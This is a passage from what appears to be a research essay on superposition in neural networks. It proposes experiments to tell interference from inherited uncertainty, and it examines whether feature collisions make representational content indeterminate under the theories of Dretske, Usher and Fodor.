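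Shi and colleagues reject the idea that a remainder that persists however large the autoencoder gets is evidence of a cap caused by interference. Increasing D does not change the load, because D is the number of directions in the autoencoder, not the number of features in the network. In addition, the lower bound on interference applies to linear estimates of feature values, whereas a sparse autoencoder is nonlinear and rebuilds the activation vector. The 18.6% figure is also an extrapolation beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues tested.

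The remainder could also have other causes. The sparsity penalty makes the estimated values too small, sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and some of the activity may not be sparse at all. Engels and colleagues also predicted part of the remainder from the activation vector h with a linear map. The average share of variance explained per unit ranged from 15% to 72%. Since the remainder is part of h, any information in it is still available to a decoder that reads h directly.

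### An experiment that could distinguish the explanations

The experiment needs a feature whose value researchers can set while everything else varies, such as whether a door in a short story is open. Researchers could write many different passages, each in two versions that differ only in whether the door is open, and record the activation vector at the end of each version. The difference between the average vectors for the two versions gives μ′. The covariance across passages, calculated separately for each version and then averaged, gives Σ.

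Researchers could then calculate μ′ᵀΣ⁻¹μ′ for random samples of units, as neuroscientists do with neurons. Repeating the measurement in models of different widths, trained on the same text, would show how information changes with width. The Pythia models are suitable because they share their training data and design. However, researchers can't set the load in a language model, so they should first make the same measurements in small autoencoders, where they can choose the number of features, the width and the number of features active at once.

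The experiment also has to vary the ambiguity of the input separately. A simple way is to choose a value for the door, then use the version of the passage with the opposite value in a random 10% of cases. The decoder must recover the chosen value. This is like secretly turning the bar in the neural experiment. It creates inherited uncertainty of a known size, because even a perfect reader of the passages would be wrong 10% of the time.

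Let ν be the difference between the average activations for the two versions. After the swaps, the averages for the two chosen values are closer together:

μ′ = (0.9 − 0.1)ν = 0.8ν

With the chosen value fixed, the swaps also add a covariance of 0.9 × 0.1 × ννᵀ. Since ν is μ′/0.8, this is

(0.09/0.64)μ′μ′ᵀ ≈ 0.14μ′μ′ᵀ

The added noise is therefore an exact differential correlation with ε ≈ 0.14, so information about the chosen value can't exceed 7.1. A feature with information of 25.3 without the swaps, as in the earlier 1,000-unit network, would have 4.9 with them. For a feature with information of 404, as in the 4,000-unit network, the swaps would reduce it to 6.9.

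These swaps would test whether the analysis can detect a known cap. Researchers could then use natural ambiguity, such as a narrator who only thinks the door was open. Hu and colleagues emphasise that later processing can't remove earlier noise. This ambiguity should therefore also limit every later layer, unless other words in the passage resolve it.

Finally, researchers need to compare linear and nonlinear decoders on passages that neither was trained on. To put both decoders on the same scale, they can square the difference between each decoder's average outputs for the two values and divide by the variance of its output. Interference from sparse features may not belong to the family of distributions for which linear and full Fisher information are equal, so a ceiling for linear decoders would not establish a cap on the information.

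### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes evenly spread feature directions, except in the column for shared directions, and features that vary by similar amounts.

| Measurement | Interference no decoder can remove | Interference a nonlinear decoder can remove | Other features share the same direction | Inherited uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear information as more units of one network are sampled | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Levels off | Levels off |
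| Shuffling passages separately for each unit | Slight fall | Slight fall | Large rise in a wide network | Large rise in a wide network |
| Wider network, same features | Rises | Rises | Rises only if the features separate | Approaches a limit set by the input |
| Nonlinear instead of linear decoder | Little gain | Large gain | No gain | No gain beyond the input's limit |
| Less ambiguous input | No change | No change | No change | Limit rises |

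If interference is in practice noise, a linear decoder should do nearly as well as any other. A nonlinear decoder should do much better if the interference can be removed, especially when few other features are active. Using passages with more people, objects and events would increase the number of active features without changing the network.

As calculated earlier, linear information should stay constant as the network widens if the load and the proportion of active features also stay constant. This would be evidence of differential correlations only if information also levelled off within one network.

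Shuffling is a useful check because information-limiting correlations and evenly spread interference predict opposite changes in information. A large increase in an artificial network, like the one in recorded brain populations, would count against evenly spread interference. The increase alone would not distinguish shared directions from inherited uncertainty or prove that information is capped, because features that vary much more than others can also create correlations that shuffling removes.

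Prieto and colleagues tested their account of constructive interference on bags of words, and testing it on stories would require another comparison. For example, a door may usually be open in stories with visitors and closed in stories with storms. If related features help to represent the door, a readout of whether it is open should work better in passages with these usual combinations than in passages where researchers have recombined the details at random. If interference only adds noise, the readout should work no better with the usual combinations.

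### How the experiment could mislead

A nonlinear decoder may do more than remove interference. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a powerful probe can compute a property that the network does not represent directly. For example, given separate features for "red" and "triangle", it could learn to detect red triangles. A better test would use a decoder that estimates the other features, subtracts their contributions from h, and then reads the target feature along a fixed direction.

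The failure of a linear probe can also be misleading. In a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, researchers could at first recover the state of the board only with nonlinear probes. The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify each piece as black or white. Later work found a linear representation when it labeled each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

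The decoder that subtracts interference depends on estimated directions for the other features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial example with only two true features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 directions scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two. A sparse autoencoder can therefore split a single feature of the network into several. If the estimated directions were wrong, the decoder would leave interference in the readout, and that interference would look irremovable. A large gain from a nonlinear decoder would therefore be stronger evidence than no gain, unless the experiment used a small network with known directions.

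Changing a passage may also change features other than the intended one. For example, saying that a door is open may suggest that someone has just left. If this raises a second feature by 0.5, and the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, the measured μ′ is w₁ + 0.5w₂. With equal noise in every direction, its squared length of 1.25 overstates the information about the door by 25%. Researchers could reduce the problem by stating each value in several ways and labelling other properties that might change with it.

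If features exclude one another, the noise for each one depends on its value. When "social security" is present at a word, no competing phrase can be active there, but when it is absent, any of them can. The average covariance could hide this difference, so researchers should also report the covariance for each value.

The number of passages has to be large compared with the number of units. For 4,096 units, the bias-corrected formula from neuroscience gives an estimate only with more than 2,049 passages for each value. If decoders need 25 times as many samples as units, as they did in Kanitscheider and colleagues' simulations of 50 neurons, the experiment needs about 100,000 passages. Collecting that many samples is much easier with a language model than with a mouse, which tires and moves, but the passages all have to be different because repeating one adds no information about the noise.

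Passages built from a few templates would cause a less obvious error. If 100 templates produced nearly all the variation, the measured noise would lie almost entirely in 99 directions or fewer. A decoder with thousands of units could then find directions with hardly any noise, and we would greatly overestimate the information. Testing the decoder on new templates would reveal the error.

Using the same passages for both versions also makes the bias correction subtract too much. The formula assumes separate samples for the two values, so it subtracts the error that independent passages would cause in the difference between the two averages, but much of that error cancels when the passages are shared. The estimated information would then be too low, and by more as the number of units grows, which could create a false cap. Researchers should therefore use different passages for the two values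 when they apply the formula, or rely on decoders tested on new passages. Decoders can also level off when they have too little training data, so a real cap should persist when the number of passages doubles.

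## What a cap or a collision implies for determinacy

An experiment like the one just described would measure how much information an activation state carries about a feature. If that amount had a cap, one might conclude that the state is partly indeterminate. This could mean that the state doesn't fix the feature's value precisely, that nothing settles which feature the state is about, or that the answer depends on which decoder reads the state. A cap limits precision, while a collision can also leave open which feature the state is about.

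Philosophers call what a state represents its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, advise researchers to distinguish content from its vehicle, the internal state or direction that has the content. Each input to a deterministic network produces exactly one activation vector h, so only the content can be indeterminate, not the vehicle. Philosophers developed their theories of content mainly for thoughts and perceptions. None appears to have applied them to superposition in detail, and Williams and colleagues mention superposition only in passing. The examples from earlier sections are simple enough to try the theories on.

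### How much each state leaves open

Inherited uncertainty is the simplest case. Suppose a network is wide enough to remove all interference, and its estimate of whether a sentence's writer is angry has an error variance of ε = 0.05. The activation vector then determines the network's estimate exactly, but determines the writer's anger only to a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the error is Gaussian, no decoder can remove this uncertainty. If 1% of writers are angry, and anger is coded as 1 and its absence as 0, an estimate of 1 makes it about 99.6% likely that the writer is angry, while an estimate of 0.5 leaves the probability at 1%.

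The value is therefore imprecise. The state could also be about either the network's estimate or the anger itself, which differ by the error.

Interference without a collision leaves a feature's value undetermined only for some decoders. In the code with three arrows at 120°, a readout of ½ for feature 1 could mean that feature 1 is active alone at half strength, or that it is active at full strength together with feature 2 or feature 3. A decoder that uses only this readout can't tell these cases apart, but one that uses the whole vector can, because the readouts for the other two features differ between the cases.

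A collision leaves the same alternatives open for every decoder. In the two-feature code h = a₁ − a₂, each feature is independently active with probability p = 0.01. The vector is zero when neither feature is active, which has probability 0.9801, and when both are, which has probability 0.0001. By Bayes' rule,

P(both active, given h = 0) = 0.0001/(0.9801 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.000102

Given h = 0, the probability that both features are active is about 1 in 9,802. The prior probability is 1 in 10,000, so observing h = 0 hardly changes it. But h = 0 rules out exactly one feature being active, so the probability that feature 1 is active falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 9,802.

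The result depends on how often the features occur. The last column gives the share of the Shannon information about the two features that is lost in h.

| Probability that each feature is active | Probability that both are active when h = 0 | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

If the two features can never occur together, h = 0 means that neither is active. Such pairs may be common in trained networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model stores features in overlapping directions because they are related, like the two sides of a coin. A coin cannot land on both sides, so a network could store heads and tails in opposite directions without making any two possible states indistinguishable.

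### Dretske's requirement of certainty

At p = 0.01, h preserves more than 99% of the information about the two features, but this figure does not specify what information h = 0 carries. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this distinction between how much information there is and what a particular signal carries. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), which summarises his 1981 book, points out that communication theory deals with averages. One can average the number of bits in two messages, but not their contents, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

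On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that P only if P has a probability of 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

By this standard, h = 0 does not carry the information that both features are absent, because there is still a 1 in 9,802 chance that they are not. Dretske discusses a similar case in which someone sees Jimmy come through the door, but it could have been his twin, Johnny. Even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour, seeing Jimmy does not carry the information that it is Jimmy. Similarly, someone who holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery does not know before the draw that the ticket will lose.

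But h = 0 carries the information that the two features have the same value, which was not certain beforehand (its probability was 0.9802). Likewise, h = 1 carries the information that feature 1 is active and feature 2 is not. For Dretske, every state of this code therefore has a definite informational content. For the 98% of inputs that give h = 0, that content is how the features compare, not whether either one is present.

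Dretske gives several reasons for requiring certainty. With any lower threshold, a state could carry each of two pieces of information but not their combination. If a network reported each of 50 features with probability 0.99 and the errors were independent, all 50 reports would be correct only about 61% of the time. A lower threshold also violates what he calls the xerox principle, that a faithful copy of a copy still carries the original information. If each of 20 layers passed on a fact with probability 0.99, the probability that it survived all 20 could be only 0.82. Finally, he thinks any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. Knowing that a ball came from a bag in which 94 of 100 balls are red isn't enough to know that the ball is red.

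In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, Suppes rejected the requirement of certainty but did not think that dropping it would be fatal to the general plan. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that in nature one state hardly ever makes another certain. Inherited uncertainty with a Gaussian error illustrates their point, because the network's estimate, however high, never makes the writer's anger certain. On Dretske's definition, the state therefore carries information about the network's estimate but never the information that the writer is angry.

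Dretske answers this kind of worry by arguing that we always measure information against a background of stable conditions. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, but we set the probability of that to zero when we ask what the pointer indicates. He accepts that the choice of background is partly pragmatic.

The joint occurrence of two rare features can't be ignored in the way a weak spring can. A weak spring is a fault in the instrument, whereas the joint occurrence is one of the conditions the code is supposed to indicate, like Johnny's early return. Dretske also requires the connection between signal and source to be lawful, so h = 0 would carry the information that neither feature is present if something prevented the two from occurring together, but not if they merely happened never to occur together in the training data.

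Ordinary interference is less of a problem under Dretske's theory. He thinks information is objective and present whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. The three-arrow vector therefore carries exact information about all three features, even if a readout along one arrow does not.

The decoder still matters a little, because his definition includes what the receiver already knows. In his example, a player learns that an opponent's knight is not on one square. This fact carries the information that the knight is on a particular other square only if the player knows that the remaining squares are occupied. Similarly, the three-arrow vector determines all three values only for a receiver who knows that no value is negative and at least one is zero.

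### Comparing probabilities

Later theories drop the requirement of certainty and compare probabilities. Usher proposed one of them in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). As Artiga and Sebastián set it out, a state Rᵢ represents a condition Sᵢ if, for every other condition Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ,

P(Rᵢ given Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ given Sⱼ)

P(Sᵢ given Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ given Rⱼ)

A state represents dogs if dogs trigger it more reliably than anything else does and it is a better sign of a dog than any other state. A state that responds to all mammals fails the second test even if dogs trigger it often.

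These conditions can assign a content to a very unreliable readout. Take the earlier network with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 50 features active at a time. With a threshold of ½, about 49 active features and 126 inactive ones have high readouts on each input, so a high readout is correct only about 28% of the time. Yet an active feature makes its own readout high 99% of the time, while that readout is high in only a few percent of the cases where any other given feature is active. A feature is also far more likely to be active when its own readout is high than when another feature's is. If single features are the only candidates, the readout therefore represents its own feature despite the frequent errors.

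Errors can be this common because they come from thousands of different combinations, none of which is a serious rival. Artiga and Sebastián describe a case in which most of the errors come from one source. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so each may trigger the same state in a predator's brain 60% of the time. That state seems to represent bees, since the predator avoids whatever triggers it, but Usher's first condition gives a tie. If bees came to look slightly less like typical bees than droneflies do, the first condition would favour droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián also object that content should not depend on how common things are, because killing some bees could then change what a frog's brain state means.

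The two-feature code also produces a tie. The vector h is zero whenever neither feature is active and whenever both are, so P(h = 0) is 1 in both conditions. Usher's measure is based on mutual information, which compares the probability of a condition after the signal with its probability before. Observing h = 0 raises the probabilities of "neither" and "both" by the same proportion, 2%, so the measure favours neither condition over the other, although Usher's idea that a concept represents its most likely cause seems to favour "neither" by a factor of 9,801.

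Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), defines the content of a signal as a list of how much it changes the probability of each possible condition. For h = 0, the list has equal small increases for "neither" and "both", and it rules out the two conditions in which exactly one feature is active. The list is definite, but it favours neither of the two remaining conditions. If we keep only what the signal rules out, we get Dretske's result that the features have the same value.

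One could also relax Usher's conditions so that tied causes share the content, as Rupert suggested for a related theory. The content of h = 0 would then be "neither or both". This seems right for some states. The eye has only three types of cone cell, so two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response. Artiga and Sebastián think such a response represents either colour, but they point out that relaxing the conditions makes an ambiguous state indistinguishable from one that is regularly mistaken. The statistics of the two-feature code do not show whether "both" is part of what h = 0 represents or an error that occurs once in 10,000 inputs.

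When uncertainty is inherited, the statistics favour the wrong candidate for what the network's state represents. The network gets information about the writer's anger only through the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality its state cannot carry more information about the anger than about the sentence. Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem. For example, the activity of a brain area that responds to faces may depend more closely on earlier visual neurons, or on anything that looks like a face, than on faces themselves.

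Eliasmith's theory also picks out the strongest statistical dependence, but it excludes causes linked to the state by an internal computation. This exclusion would remove the network's own estimate from the candidates, but not the wording of the sentence. It may also rule out too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body.

The readout with 10,000 features has a similar problem. The condition "this feature is active, or others add up to the same effect" matches a high readout better than "this feature is active" does. Usher's conditions pick out the feature only if someone has already excluded such combinations.

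### How the network uses the state

Another way to choose between candidates is to look at how the system uses the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mercury thermometer whose column responds to air pressure as well as temperature. The same column could serve as a pressure gauge, so its function, rather than its physical response, settles what it measures. Similarly, if later layers use a readout to respond to one feature, interference from other features need not become part of what the readout represents.

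In Eliasmith's (2005) theory, a representation's content depends on the statistics and also on how the brain uses it, through the neural decoders that define how the brain transforms it next. Shea gives use a larger role in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), where a correlation contributes to content only if it helps explain how the system performs its tasks.

Shea holds that these tasks can come from learning as well as evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as a response to the Swampman thought experiment, in which an exact duplicate of a person comes into existence by chance. Classical theories based on evolutionary history imply that Swampman's brain states have no content. A trained network also lacks an evolutionary history, but it has a training history.

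Harding has turned ideas of this kind into tests for language models. According to Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Harding requires that a state carry information about a property, that the system use that information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Chalmers treats the last requirement as a test for theories of content, not as part of what determines a particular state's content.

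Two imaginary networks receive the same inputs and contain the same code, h = a₁ − a₂. The first responds to feature 1 when h is positive and to feature 2 when h is negative. When h is zero, it behaves as if both features were absent, which is a mistake if both are present. The second squares h and raises an alarm when the features differ. When h is zero, it raises no alarm, which is correct even if both features are present. On an account based on use, h = 0 means "neither" in the first network and "the same" in the second, even though h has identical statistics in both.

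How the first network's state is used makes its content definite but does not restore any information. The network still cannot detect the rare inputs in which both features are present. The collision now counts as a cause of misrepresentation instead of ambiguity.

For ordinary interference, an account based on use treats the network's later layers as the relevant decoder. If those layers read each feature along a fixed direction, the separate values that a better decoder could recover remain in h but do not affect the network's behaviour. Harding and Shea would then have no reason to say that the network represents those values.

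Researchers often test whether a model uses a feature by changing h and observing the output, and superposition complicates this too. In the three-arrow code, w₁ equals −(w₂ + w₃). Adding one unit of feature 1 is therefore the same intervention as removing one unit each of features 2 and 3, and the output can't show which the researcher has done. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding raises a related objection to Iterative Null Space Projection, a method that removes the directions from which a linear probe can detect a property. She argues that it fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding alternatives.

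Use can also help with inherited uncertainty. If training rewarded a network for apologising to angry writers, its state arguably has the function of tracking anger, even if it does so imperfectly. Artiga and Sebastián recommend functions for this purpose, but they worry that if a state correlates best with one thing and represents another, it is unclear how much information still contributes to the theory. Usher, replying to a different theory in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that statistics and success at categorising can explain misrepresentation without functions.

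Training may not single out the writer's anger anyway. If people labelled the training sentences, training rewarded the network for matching their labels, so the state's function might be to track sentences that readers would call angry. Telling the two apart would require sentences where readers were wrong about whether the writer was angry.

### Fodor's disjunction problem

Deciding which of a state's causes it represents is a long-standing problem for theories of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor gave it its best-known form, the disjunction problem, in 1984. Suppose dogs cause a brain state, but so do foxes in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken when a fox causes it. But if it meant "dog or fox", it would be correct in both cases. A theory that bases content on causes must explain why the state means only "dog" when foxes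 also cause it.

Interference also makes it unclear what a single readout represents. A high value can have many causes, including the readout's own feature and chance combinations of other features, and the readout alone provides no basis for counting only its own feature as its content.

If there are no collisions, every combination of features produces a different activation vector, so no two combinations compete as causes of the same state. In Fodor's example, by contrast, the dog and the fox produce the same state. The problem here came from looking at one readout instead of the whole vector. Interference without a collision therefore resembles the disjunction problem, but is an instance of it only for a decoder limited to one readout.

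Eliminating interference would not solve Fodor's problem either. A network could store every feature in a perpendicular direction and still activate its "dog" feature for a fox in poor light. That error, like inherited uncertainty, would arise before the network stored the feature.

A collision is a true instance of Fodor's disjunction problem, because the same state has two possible causes and no later layer can distinguish them. It is also a hard case for Fodor's own solution, the theory of asymmetric dependence. On this theory, a state caused by both dogs and foxes means "dog" if foxes cause it only because dogs do, so that foxes would stop causing it if dogs stopped, but not the reverse.

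The Encyclopedia describes a counterexample involving jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. A mental state that responded to one would respond to the other, so neither response depends asymmetrically on the other. The theory can't give the state the content "jadeite" or "nephrite", and the Encyclopedia argues that it can't give it the content "jade" either. Similarly, if a layer receives only the sum of two features, any change that stopped it from responding to feature 1 on its own would also stop it from responding to feature 2 on its own.

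Asymmetric dependence has trouble with constructive interference too. In the bag-of-words network that Prieto and colleagues trained, "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". If someone deleted what "Christmas" contributes to the activation vector but left its readout unchanged, "December" would still raise that readout. The effect of "December" therefore doesn't depend on the effect of "Christmas" in the way Fodor requires.

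The training data creates a historical dependence, but Fodor excludes this kind for good reason. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, but that does not make salivation mean "food".

The "Christmas" example also shows that the problem arises even without errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a question about an animal named Fido can cause the thought of a dog without causing a false belief. A theory must still explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question. Similarly, when "December" raises the readout for "Christmas" in a block that contains both words, the readout becomes more accurate, but we still need a reason to say that it represents "Christmas" and not the time of year.

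Another possible solution is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. For a network, normal conditions might be inputs with few active features. Two rare features are then seldom active together, so h = 0 would mean "neither". The Encyclopedia reports Fodor's reply to such proposals, that we would still have to explain why the state keeps its meaning when conditions are not normal. On inputs where both features are often active, "neither or both" describes the causes of h = 0 just as well.

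Dretske appeals to learning instead. If a child learns to say "bird" in response to birds and then says it on seeing an airplane, the child has made a mistake, because the internal state behind the word developed to carry information about birds. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also argued that if a fox had appeared just before the end of someone's training with dogs, it would have triggered the same state, so the person might equally have learned "dog or fox".

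The first objection is weaker for a network with fixed weights, because its training has a clear end. The second objection applies directly to the two-feature code. If both features had occurred together once during training, h would have been 0. But if they had often occurred together, the network might have learned a different code, since the small networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to give opposing directions only to features that rarely occurred together. Researchers can test this by retraining the network on different data, which is not possible with a child.

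### Limited precision and indeterminate content

A critic could accept all these calculations and still deny that a cap makes content indeterminate. A speedometer accurate to within 5 mph is about speed just as much as a perfect one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about thought, using the example that one can think about Toronto without knowing everything about it.

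Dretske argues that recognising something requires a loss of information. In the chapter *Sensation and Perception* (1981), he imagines a device that tells a new driver when to change gear. It converts 100 possible speeds into four tones, one of which sounds whenever the car is going between 25 and 49 mph. The speedometer carries about 6.6 bits and this tone only 2, but the tone still has a definite content. By ignoring the difference between 32 and 43 mph, the device classifies both as speeds for third gear.

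The critic is right that a cap on information doesn't change which feature a state is about. If differential correlations or inherited uncertainty limit the information about a feature to 20, they only restrict how finely anyone can read its value. Reducing the typical error from 0.22 to 0.02 would still leave open whether the state is about the writer's anger or the network's estimate of it.

Perfect precision would not settle that choice either. Dretske notes that every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. To find out which of these a child has learned to recognise, we have to test the child on something that contains oxygen but is not water, such as rust. The precision of a state therefore does not determine whether its content is definite.

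The argument from the speedometer does not extend to collisions. The speeds that a tone leaves open form a single range, and the same gear suits all of them. After h = 0, feature 1 can only be fully absent or fully present. Yet this state scores very well on precision. Given h = 0 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation of feature 1 is only about 0.01, far below the 0.22 of the inherited error. Precision averages over the possibilities, so a rare alternative hardly affects it, even if that alternative is the opposite of what the state usually indicates.

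The critic might answer that "the two features have the same value" is also a definite content. That is true, and it means the indeterminacy is relative to a list of features. Suppose researchers instead describe the same inputs by the sum and difference of the two values. Then h determines the difference exactly, so no two values of the difference collide. Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has one true decomposition into features. They point out that philosophers of science often accept several decompositions of the same mechanism, each useful for a different purpose.

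However, a new list does not recover the information lost in the collision. The sum is now a feature that h does not reliably represent, so a researcher still cannot tell whether h = 0 means "both" or "neither". But one list can describe a given network more faithfully than another. Of the two imaginary networks above, the one that responds to each feature separately fits the original list, and the one that raises an alarm when the features differ fits the new one.
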